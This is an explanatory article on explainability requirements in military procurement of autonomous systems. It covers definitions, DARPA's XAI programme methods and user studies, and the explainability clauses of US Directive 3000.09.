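# Explainability Requirements in Military Procurement of Autonomous Systems

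## What counts as an explanation, and who in a military needs one?

Explainability requirements are demands that people be able to account for what software does in terms they understand. In military procurement, which covers how armed forces specify, buy and test equipment, they mostly concern systems built on machine learning, from software that proposes targets to weapons that find and attack a target on their own. Since 2016 the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO have each stated that military AI should be explainable, traceable or understood by the people responsible for it. The choice of word matters because a supplier delivers what a contract specifies, and "explainable" on its own specifies very little.

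In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road. Its image classifier, software that labels what the camera records, draws a box around a vehicle, and the operator's screen shows "tank, 0.91".

### Why the label comes without a reason

The classifier is a neural network, which computes its answers using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on images that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules such as "a tank has tracks and a turret". The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The trained network sorts those images well, but its weights are not labelled with features such as "gun barrel", and there is no line of code where an engineer could read the reason for an answer.

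When the vehicle comes into view, the network turns the pixels into one raw score for each label on its list. Suppose the scores are 4.0 for tank, 1.4 for lorry and 0.3 for tractor. A standard last step, the softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(tank) = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.4 + e^0.3) = 54.6 / 60.0 = 0.91

An image-recognition network might give a vehicle scores of 0.91 for tank, 0.07 for lorry and 0.02 for tractor. The scores for these three labels always add up to one, even if the vehicle is a combine harvester. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked on similar images that about 91 in every 100 labels with that score are correct.

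David Gunning, who ran the explainability programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar output to show what such outputs leave out. A slide in his *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) pairs "This is a cat (p = .93)" with six questions from a user, including why the system gave that answer, why it did not give another, and when it fails. The improved version adds that the cat has fur, whiskers and claws. For the drone, an explanation would ideally mention a turret. But most tanks in the training images may have stood on churned mud, and a user who sees only "Tank, 0.91" cannot tell whether the score depends mainly on the tank or the mud.

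### Four words that overlap

Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs or behaviour in terms a given person understands. Interpretability is narrower. It is the degree to which a person can follow the model's own workings directly, without a separate explaining method. Transparency concerns how much information about the system reaches people, and traceability means keeping records of data, design choices, versions and events so that someone can later reconstruct how engineers built the system and what it did. A drone's maker could hand over every weight and training image and keep complete logs, yet have nobody on staff who could explain why the drone classified a particular vehicle as a tank.

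Published documents define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, links transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why", so interpretability covers what an output means to its user. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the understanding that a particular person gains and can use. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard in which explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. A military that contracts for an "interpretable" classifier without defining the term might therefore get a simpler model or a better training course.

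Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the label a classifier gives a vehicle in one frame. A global explanation covers the classifier's general behaviour, including what it tends to rely on and which conditions cause errors. Someone can know that the classifier confuses tanks with tracked excavators in snow without knowing why it gave a particular vehicle its label.

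Engineers can produce an explanation in two ways. They can build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, where the path through the branches is the reason for each answer and the whole tree shows the general behaviour. Or they can keep the opaque network and run a second method on it afterwards to produce a post hoc explanation, such as a heat map of the pixels that most affected the score. Whether readable models are less accurate is disputed. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) reports the common view that they are, along with computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that in many cases they need not be.

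A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish decision accuracy, whether the label is correct, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation reflects how the system arrived at that label. For example, a classifier may correctly label a vehicle as a tank based on the mud in the image, while the heat map highlights the turret. The operator then trusts the classifier more because of a false explanation. By 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

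### Five people, one label

In work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Tomsett and colleagues argued that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. In one of their scenarios, a mission to kill or capture someone, analysts run the recognition software, a commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine it later. The drone involves slightly more roles.

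The operator has only seconds to decide whether to believe the classifier's label. She wants to know which part of the image led to it, what the second most likely label was, and whether dust or a steep camera angle has put the classifier outside the conditions it was designed for. For her, a short explanation is more useful than a complete one. Phillips and colleagues give a tornado warning as an example of an explanation that works because it is short.

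The operator's commander may never see the screen. He weighs the classifier's label for a vehicle against other intelligence, the people nearby and the value of the target. It helps him to have a figure for how often the classifier errs over similar terrain. Tomsett and colleagues thought the model's internals would rarely matter to someone in his position unless he also operated the system.

The test engineer works months earlier, on thousands of labels. She needs error rates by weather, range and vehicle type, the origin and make-up of the training data, and enough access to repeat the supplier's own trials. Reasons for single outputs become useful to her when errors cluster, because heat maps that repeatedly highlight mud, for example, are a clue to the fault.

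The legal reviewer also needs an explanation before fielding. A legal weapons review is a state's check that its forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct one. The United States is not a party but requires legal reviews under its own policy. The reviewer wants to know whether a commander can foresee what the system will hit in given surroundings and how it will behave around civilian vehicles, and a heat map of one tank is almost no help with that.

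An accident investigator needs an explanation after the event, for example when a target labelled as a tank turns out to have been a civilian lorry. She needs the original frame, the software version, the score, what the operator's screen showed and who approved the strike. If she also wants the reason for the label, the system must have stored it at the time or be able to reproduce it exactly. Tomsett and colleagues note that this can take a lot of resources when a model keeps updating itself in use. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe has a graded scale for investigators. For robots, it starts with a device that records the surroundings, moves up to time-stamped logs of sensor inputs and commands, then to logs of high-level decisions and the reasons for them, and ends with tools for visualising the log.

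No single explanation meets all of these needs. The heat map might help the operator and sometimes the engineer. A long test report would suit the reviewer but be unusable in flight. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) calls explanations made for other roles useless to a given stakeholder, which is a little strong, since the engineer and the reviewer could share a good deal of evidence. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) proposes a layered package from which each recipient unpacks the part they need. That is a sensible way to deliver several explanations, but someone still has to specify each of them. People also change roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took up other viewpoints at different times. An operator called before an inquiry will want the log as much as the investigator does.

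A military buyer also has to consider the target of an operation, such as a tank crew, who would like to know how to avoid detection, as Tomsett and colleagues point out. A leaked account of what the classifier responds to would show them how to camouflage themselves. Some explanations will therefore have to stay secret, even from people who would have a good claim to them in civilian life.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a template that people drafting requirements can use. It has three blanks: the group of people who need the explanation (G), the context in which they need it (C), and the explanandum, or thing to be explained (X). For the drone, G could be an operator with standard training, C a live flight with ten seconds to respond, and X the label on the current vehicle. If G were the investigator instead, both C and X would change.

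### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

How useful an explanation can be depends on what happens after the classifier labels an object. The same neural network could be part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon system. If an operator reads "tank, 0.91" and decides whether to call in a strike, the classifier is part of a decision-support system, which ranks, recommends or summarises for a human who decides. If the drone carries a warhead and dives at whatever it has labelled a tank, it is an autonomous weapon system, which Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (styled the Department of War since September 2025) defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

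*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system leads to harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. A reason displayed beside a decision-support system's label can therefore prevent a bad strike, provided the operator has time to doubt the label. Once an autonomous weapon can no longer be recalled, the reason for a particular label can only serve as evidence afterwards, so the commander has to understand before launch how the weapon behaves in general.

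The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is not firm. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which a human decides to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection. If an operator approves every recommendation, a decision-support system functions in practice as an autonomous weapon. The distinction still matters legally, because Article 36 reviews clearly cover autonomous weapons, but how far they cover decision-support software is unsettled. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that they should cover software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use weapons.

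Autonomy and opacity are separate properties. The US definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention machine learning, as Gregory Allen pointed out in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. His example is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that can circle for up to nine hours and attack the source of radar emissions that match a stored library. That rule is easy to explain. An opaque classifier that only advises a human is hard to explain, but it is not a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found that there was still no international agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

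### From policy to fielded product

A demand for explanation passes through a chain of documents and decisions before it affects the drone. A policy sets an aim, for instance that the people responsible for an AI system understand it. Military staff turn the aim into a requirement, a statement of what the equipment must do, such as "the display shall show the two most likely labels". The solicitation lists the requirements and invites companies to bid. The contract fixes what the winner must deliver, including any logs, manuals and training data. Testers check the system against the requirements. At acceptance, the buyer formally agrees that the goods meet the contract, and at fielding, units receive them. The demand can be dropped at any of these steps. If the requirement lists only range, speed and detection rate, testers have no display to check and the supplier doesn't have to give the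 operator any explanation, even if the policy called for understanding.

US policy requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) stresses that the directive does not regulate research, prototyping or experimentation. Software also keeps changing after acceptance, so once engineers retrain the classifier on new images, the test report describes an older model. The CSIS commentary asked whether a weapon should return to senior review after every retraining, and suggested that reviewers instead approve the procedure for retraining and testing. The Pentagon is also changing parts of its acquisition process. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected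 copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

The documents also differ in force. Treaties bind the states that join them, and statutes bind the defence ministries and companies they cover. Procurement regulations bind purchasing officials and often require specific clauses in their contracts. An internal directive binds a department's staff but does not by itself bind suppliers, and the department's leaders can rewrite it. Horowitz observed in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace Directive 3000.09. The contract binds the supplier and gives the buyer grounds to refuse delivery.

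Principles, toolkits and guidance are voluntary unless something else makes them compulsory, and so are most technical standards, even those worded as requirements. The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe became IEEE Standard 7001-2021. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, based on properties that a system either has or lacks. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, so a buyer who wrote only "shall comply" could get only a manual. In the paper's worked example, a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots is more careful. It picks a level for each audience and records why it does not need higher levels for users and accident investigators.

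### A scale of demands

Explainability demands on a military system fall into four kinds, here roughly in order of technical difficulty.

| Demand | What the supplier provides for the drone | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | Stored frames, scores, software versions and operator commands; a history of the training data | Accident investigator |
| General understanding of the system | A plain account of how the classifier works, where it has passed tests and where it fails, with training to match | Commander, test engineer, legal reviewer |
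| Clear operator display | The image, label, score and runner-up, with a warning outside tested conditions | Operator |
| Reasons for individual outputs | An account of why this vehicle came out as "tank" | Operator; engineer or investigator tracing a fault |

A supplier can meet the first three with a network that nobody can interpret. Only the fourth requires a readable model or a post hoc method, and a buyer who asks for it also needs a way to check that the reasons are true. Meeting a harder demand does not guarantee meeting the easier ones. A drone could show its operator a reason for every label but store none of them, and the investigator would have nothing to work from.

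## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme do and find?

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme paid universities and companies from 2017 to 2021 to build machine-learning systems that explain their outputs, and to test those explanations on people. It addressed the hardest demand a military buyer can make, which is to explain a specific output, such as why the system classified a particular vehicle as a tank. Its results show roughly what a supplier could have delivered in 2021 if a contract had required such explanations.

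### Six questions and eleven teams

DARPA conceived the programme in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme's two successive managers, its head of evaluation and a technical adviser wrote this retrospective. Gunning's call for proposals is dated 10 August 2016, and the briefing for bidders took place the next day.

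Gunning's slides for that briefing already contain the six user questions that appear beside the cat in the 2017 version. The first two, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", call for local explanations. The next three, about when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it, call for global ones. The last is "How do I correct an error?", but error correction was optional from the start; the slides mark it "perhaps" and list it under extra credit. The questions were always meant to come from an end user who relies on the system, such as an analyst or operator, and not from the engineer who built it.

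DARPA set two challenge problems. In data analytics, a classifier searches large collections of video, images and text for events of interest, such as two trucks loading, and an analyst decides which finds to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated drone or other agent learns to carry out missions by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. After a mission, an operator reads the explanations and decides which tasks to delegate next time. According to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA chose these areas because each paired an important kind of machine learning with a military need, namely intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

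The slides give no total budget. In them, DARPA told bidders to expect eight to twelve development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It picked eleven, so four years at those rates would total $35 million to $88 million, before the cost of psychologists and evaluators. Daigle (2017) reported in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* that Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year, at the top of the range.

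A twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It produced a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). The team was then supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computer model that predicted which explanations would work. Gunning and colleagues concede that this was "a bridge too far", and the team delivered descriptive models instead. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

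The original plan also had every developer work on common test problems in the second phase. The managers dropped that in favour of a wider range of problems, which probably produced more interesting research. As a result, the programme never compared its methods on the same task, so a buyer cannot look up which one performed best.

### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

The programme began from the belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate this with a graph of learning performance against explainability. It places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the readable but less accurate end. They call the graph "notional", meaning that the positions are based on expert opinion, not measurements.

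DARPA funded three ways of improving on those positions. "Deep explanation" alters a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to describe what the first one does. "Interpretable models" start from structures that people can read, which researchers then try to make more accurate. "Model induction" experiments on the original model from outside and infers a simpler model of its behaviour. The plan was to let future developers choose an explainable deep network for tasks that needed accuracy or a better decision tree for tasks that needed clarity.

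By 2021 the managers had partly changed their minds, and Gunning and colleagues report evidence from the programme that explainability can improve performance. They reason that a network trained to produce explanations as well as answers gets extra feedback, which pushes it towards better internal representations. For instance, a classifier that has to name the turret is less free to rely on mud. They add that this may not always hold and that much work remains to find out when it does.

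The programme weakened the assumption that more explainable models are less accurate, but it did not measure how accuracy varies with explainability. The trade-off may exist for some tasks and not others, so if a supplier says that explanations would reduce accuracy, a buyer can ask for a test of that claim.

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, the Charles River team's account of its work, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) suggest that a simpler, less capable AI may work better with a human than a more capable one whose behaviour people cannot predict. If so, choosing a model by how well it performs alone can give an operator the wrong one.

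### How four of the methods work

**Masking an image.** The heat maps described earlier are also known as saliency maps, and one way of making them requires no access to the network's insides. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed it at Boston University, a member of the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. A program makes a coarse grid, switches each cell on or off at random, and stretches the grid over the image with soft edges, so that some parts of the scene go dark. It feeds the masked image to the network and notes the score for the label in question. Then it repeats this with many other random masks. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score across the masks that left it visible:

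importance of pixel ≈ sum of (score × pixel's visibility) / (number of masks × average visibility)

If the drone's classifier gives "tank" an average score of 0.80 when the mud is visible and 0.50 when the turret is visible, the map will be brightest over the mud. In a real case from the paper, a standard network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" lit up over the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

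They also proposed two tests of whether a map is true to the network. The "deletion" test removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures how the network's score changes. If the map is right, the score falls quickly. A map that highlights the turret when the network relies on the mud would fail, because the score would stay high after the turret was removed. The "insertion" test adds pixels in the same order and checks for a quick rise. Both tests are better than asking a person whether the map looks sensible, since a network may really be using the road to recognise a car. However, removing or adding pixels creates unnatural images, which the network may misclassify. For example, it may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon.

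A test engineer could run this method on a supplier's sealed model, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, still includes it among methods for object detectors. But a map shows only where the evidence lies, so the viewer has to guess what about the turret matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers used such maps to explain software that plays Atari games. They found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify, and recommended using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those by changing the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the maps' use on learning agents as mainly exploratory. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more broadly that popular explanation tools blur correlation and causation and can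 highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the predicted outcome.

**Splitting up the reward.** A reinforcement-learning agent typically attaches one number to each action it could take, its prediction of the total future reward, and picks the action with the highest number. The number gives no hint of the costs and benefits behind it. Reward decomposition trains the agent to predict each type of reward separately and to add up the parts:

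Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, Q is the predicted total reward, and each numbered Q covers one type of reward. At Oregon State University, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues used the method in a simple war game (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). The agent controls a tank that must attack something in one of four quadrants every turn. It earns points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to its own side. The figures below are invented and omit the game's separate rewards for towns and cities.

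| Predicted future reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +50 | +20 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +30 | +100 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −5 | −20 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −15 | −50 |
| Total | +60 | +50 |

The agent attacks the large fort because it predicts a total of 60 points for that attack and 50 for attacking the small fort. The small fort would bring in 40 more points from enemy losses (120 against 80), but the agent predicts 50 more points of friendly losses there (70 against 20). A user who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the large fort is the more valuable target.

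The user can now ask whether those predicted friendly losses are realistic, and in the study they often were not. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random, including firing on its own side, and its learning method built the results of those actions into its predictions. The random actions stopped after training, but the pessimistic predictions remained. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight of their 124 participants noticed it, and all eight had seen a breakdown of the rewards.

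Unlike a heat map, this explanation uses the same numbers that determine the action, so its comparison of the totals is always accurate. It does not explain why the agent predicts 50 points from destroyed forts, because a neural network also produces each part of the total. The developer also has to define the reward types before training, which makes the method hard to add to a finished product.

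A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in circumstances that would have changed the output. The Charles River team listed things a user would recognise, such as an enemy's position, changed them one at a time in a simulation, and recorded what the agent did. The team then fitted a separate causal model to the results. A user could then learn, for example, that the agent turned west because of an enemy and would otherwise have kept going.

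Druce and colleagues explain that changing pixels would not have produced useful explanations, because people don't think in pixels. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation is that it would have detected the pedestrian if they had worn brighter clothing. There are also usually too many true explanations. When flowers die, for example, they would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had. People easily pick the gardener, but the team had no general way to make software do so.

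**Showing examples.** Rutgers University worked on "Bayesian teaching", which treats explanation as a lesson. The software uses a model of how people learn from examples to find a small set of training data that would lead a learner to the classifier's conclusion. In a slide from Gunning's 2017 update, the system explains why it labelled a face "angry" by showing similar and dissimilar faces. Gunning and Aha report that such examples helped people reason more accurately about a model when the images were unfamiliar, and judge when to trust it when the images were familiar. The drone's operator could take in three earlier tanks at a glance, but if all three stood on mud, she would still have to work out for herself whether the tank or the mud had mattered to the classification.

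### An agent with no reasons to give

The Charles River team's most awkward finding came from an agent trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanations of its behaviour made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem lay in the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. These changes should not have made the game much harder, but the agent's score fell sharply every time.

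The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met rather than learning a general rule. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out because the script says so, without knowing what the character would do in another scene. They saw similar weaknesses across several games and learning algorithms. Training on varied conditions helped. After training on 10,000 variants of one game, the better of two algorithms coped with 90 per cent of new variants and the other with 80 per cent.

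This may be the programme's most useful finding for procurement. A buyer who requires a system to give reasons is assuming that it has some. Changing the conditions and watching the score exposed the fault in the Amidar agent, which an explanation tool that always produces a fluent answer would have hidden. Buyers who want explanations therefore need this kind of trial as well.

### What the user studies found

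DARPA wanted to know whether explanations helped people, which no automatic score could settle. Gunning and Aha list five things for the teams to assess:

- the quality of the explanation against set criteria
- the user's satisfaction with it
- the user's mental model, meaning how well they understand the system and can predict it
- performance on the task
- appropriate trust, meaning whether the user relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong

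User satisfaction is the easiest measure of an explanation to collect and the least informative. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a chess-teaching assistant and found that most explanations raise satisfaction, whether or not they are good.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, many through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Naval Research Laboratory scored each team's study design, which kept standards up. The retrospective does not combine the results into an overall estimate of how much explanations help, so evidence on that question has to come from individual experiments.

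In one of the clearer experiments, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each person saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the next target of the agent's tank, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

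People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither. Reward bars contributed more to this than saliency maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant. But accuracy in predicting the agent's choices varied from turn to turn, and no group improved with practice. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On three turns, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Some of those with both had tried to weigh everything on the screen, while people without explanations used a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, that happened to be right. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

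Prediction may be an unfair test. In later work from the same group, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that the traditional way of scoring predictions can give misleading results. But a commander still needs to be able to predict what a system will do next, as well as describe it.

The Oregon State group then switched to a new agent that plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, which users could inspect (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*). In a small comparison with 11 people in each group, those who could see the tree made 48 remarks that drew on the explanations, while those who could not made 20.

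The larger gain came from giving users a review procedure. The group borrowed the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. The user says what should happen before each decision under review, then records what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. In a controlled experiment, two groups of experienced gamers looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning with the same explanations on screen. Those who followed the review procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. A buyer who specified only the display would have missed this improvement.

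Charles River's final study came closest to testing appropriate trust. Participants defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II with two groups of five marines, and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had planted faults that made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. One fault made it stop fighting if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then again after studying explanations of its past actions.

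After the explanations, participants understood the helper better, made better decisions about when to use it, and scored higher. Some even moved their own marines to lure enemies away from the spot that triggered a fault. Practice could account for part of the gain, since the explanations came last, although Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. The planted faults also followed rules simple enough to state in a sentence, unlike the Amidar agent's failures and perhaps those of a real classifier.

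Getting participants to accept the explanations took effort. They had 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II and firm ideas about how game AI behaves. Some dismissed the helper after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail in that way. Several attributed feelings to the helper, saying that it was scared of big enemies. The researchers overcame these problems with a guided tutorial in which participants read explanations aloud and said what the explanations meant, using sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play. An earlier version of the experiment had disappointing results because nobody could explain a more sophisticated agent to a non-expert in about an hour.

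### The distance from military use, and what DARPA received

The students, gamers and online workers in these experiments played games rather than making military decisions. Other teams tested their systems on cooking videos, driving simulators and questions about photographs. The Palo Alto Research Center's team, which included the Army Cyber Institute, came closest to a military setting. It built a system to explain a simulated drone's behaviour, and Gunning and Aha reported plans to evaluate the system with drone operators and analysts.

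The experiments differ from combat even more in the time people had than in the choice of participants. Anderson and colleagues gave people up to eight minutes for most decisions, and some still ran out of time. Charles River ruled out explanations during play because its agents were too complex, and offered them only between games. The operator watching the road has seconds. The results therefore apply most directly to training, testing before fielding and review after a mission, where people have time to study a system and come back to it. They provide little evidence about whether an on-screen explanation would stop a bad strike.

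Gunning and colleagues write that there is no universal solution and that measuring whether an explanation works remains hard. They had every reason to present the programme well, so these admissions are more believable than their praise. They also highlight a Berkeley result in which letting users give a system advice improved their trust beyond what explanations achieved, though more trust is only an improvement if the system is trustworthy.

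DARPA had planned to finish with a library of software modules that others could refine for defence or commercial products. The programme instead produced the XAI Toolkit (XAITK), a public collection of its code, papers, reports and lessons. The psychology team also wrote a 2021 technical report, listed in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, with recommendations for testing how people and AI systems work together. In May 2022 a website of the Pentagon's operational test office carried a summary of the programme, the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022). A military buyer could take methods and study designs from these materials, but would still have to write the requirement and pay someone to adapt the research code to a working system.

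## What do US rules require?

The main US policy texts call for documentation, for people who understand the system in general and, in weapons, for a display that trained operators can read. None of them directs buyers to ask for the reasons behind individual outputs, although DARPA's teams had shown by 2021 that software could give such reasons for some outputs, at least in games and laboratory tasks. The word "explainable" occurs once in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a clause added in the 2023 revision.

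### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department's revision of 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that wording, and neither version defines "appropriate".

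Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new text an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it did not radically change the old one. The changes that concern explanation are small.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
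| Operator's display | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | The same, for example by showing what the operator must do and what the system will do |
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Explainability | No clause | Technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can explain |
| AI principles | None | AI functions must be consistent with the department's five ethical principles |
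| Systems that are not weapons | No general exclusion | Expressly excluded |

Suppose the drone over the road carries a warhead. Under either version of the directive, its display must make sense to a trained operator, report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that the operator should be able to see which steps she performs and which the drone performs. That could stop her from launching a weapon she wrongly believes will wait for her approval. But "system status" need not include the second most likely label or a warning that the classifier wasn't tested in such dusty conditions. The directive also doesn't require the display to give any reasons for the label "tank".

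Both versions of the directive are firmer on general understanding. The armed services must set up training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders how a system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Before a system is fielded, senior officials must check that this training exists and that people use it. The clause does well against the three-blank template described earlier because it names who needs to understand (operators and commanders), what they need to understand, and the conditions in which they need it. It dates from 2012, more than a decade before the department added the word "explainable" to the directive, and is probably the more useful of the two provisions.

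### The clause on explainability

The 2023 revision added a clause to the list of features that designers must build into a weapon's hardware and software. The list already included safety mechanisms, protection against tampering, and controls. The new clause requires a weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

For every item on the list, designers need only provide "appropriate" features, consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. The directive's glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A drone that attacks vehicles near a town should therefore meet a higher standard than one that jams radars at sea. This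 is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but the directive sets no levels, so a programme office can decide for itself that a low-risk weapon needs very little explaining.

The clause is also general about what must be explained. A supplier could explain the technology by describing what kind of neural network the drone uses and how engineers trained it, and explain the data sources by listing where the images came from, without explaining why the drone labelled a particular vehicle a tank. The wording allows the argument that a technology isn't explainable unless its individual outputs are, but it doesn't require that reading, and a supplier with a fixed budget will prefer the one that is cheaper to meet.

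The directive's glossary does not define "relevant personnel", so the term could cover operators, test engineers, lawyers or as few as two specialists at a headquarters. The technology has to be explainable *by* these people, which means they must be able to explain it themselves. Software that generates explanations might help them, but a good manual and a week-long course would too.

The directive also makes no office or service responsible for the clause. Its lists of duties for each senior office and for the services repeat the requirements for safety, cybersecurity and an understandable display, but not the one for explainability. The checklist that senior officials must work through before they approve an autonomous weapon also omits explainability, although it includes consistency with the AI ethical principles. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the department interprets the clause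 in practice, because it has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The clause still has some use. The word "auditable" gives a test engineer grounds to insist on seeing the training data, which might reveal that most of the tanks stood on mud. The clause also applies to weapons that skip the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, and several classes of weapon never need it, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks. Neither the waiver nor the exemptions cover the design rules, which include the explainability clause.

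### Decision-support systems and other exclusions

The 2023 directive does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last exclusion is new and covers most decision-support software. On an ordinary reading, a program on a headquarters computer that ranks possible targets for an officer is not a weapon system. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary, so the scope of the exclusion depends on that dictionary.

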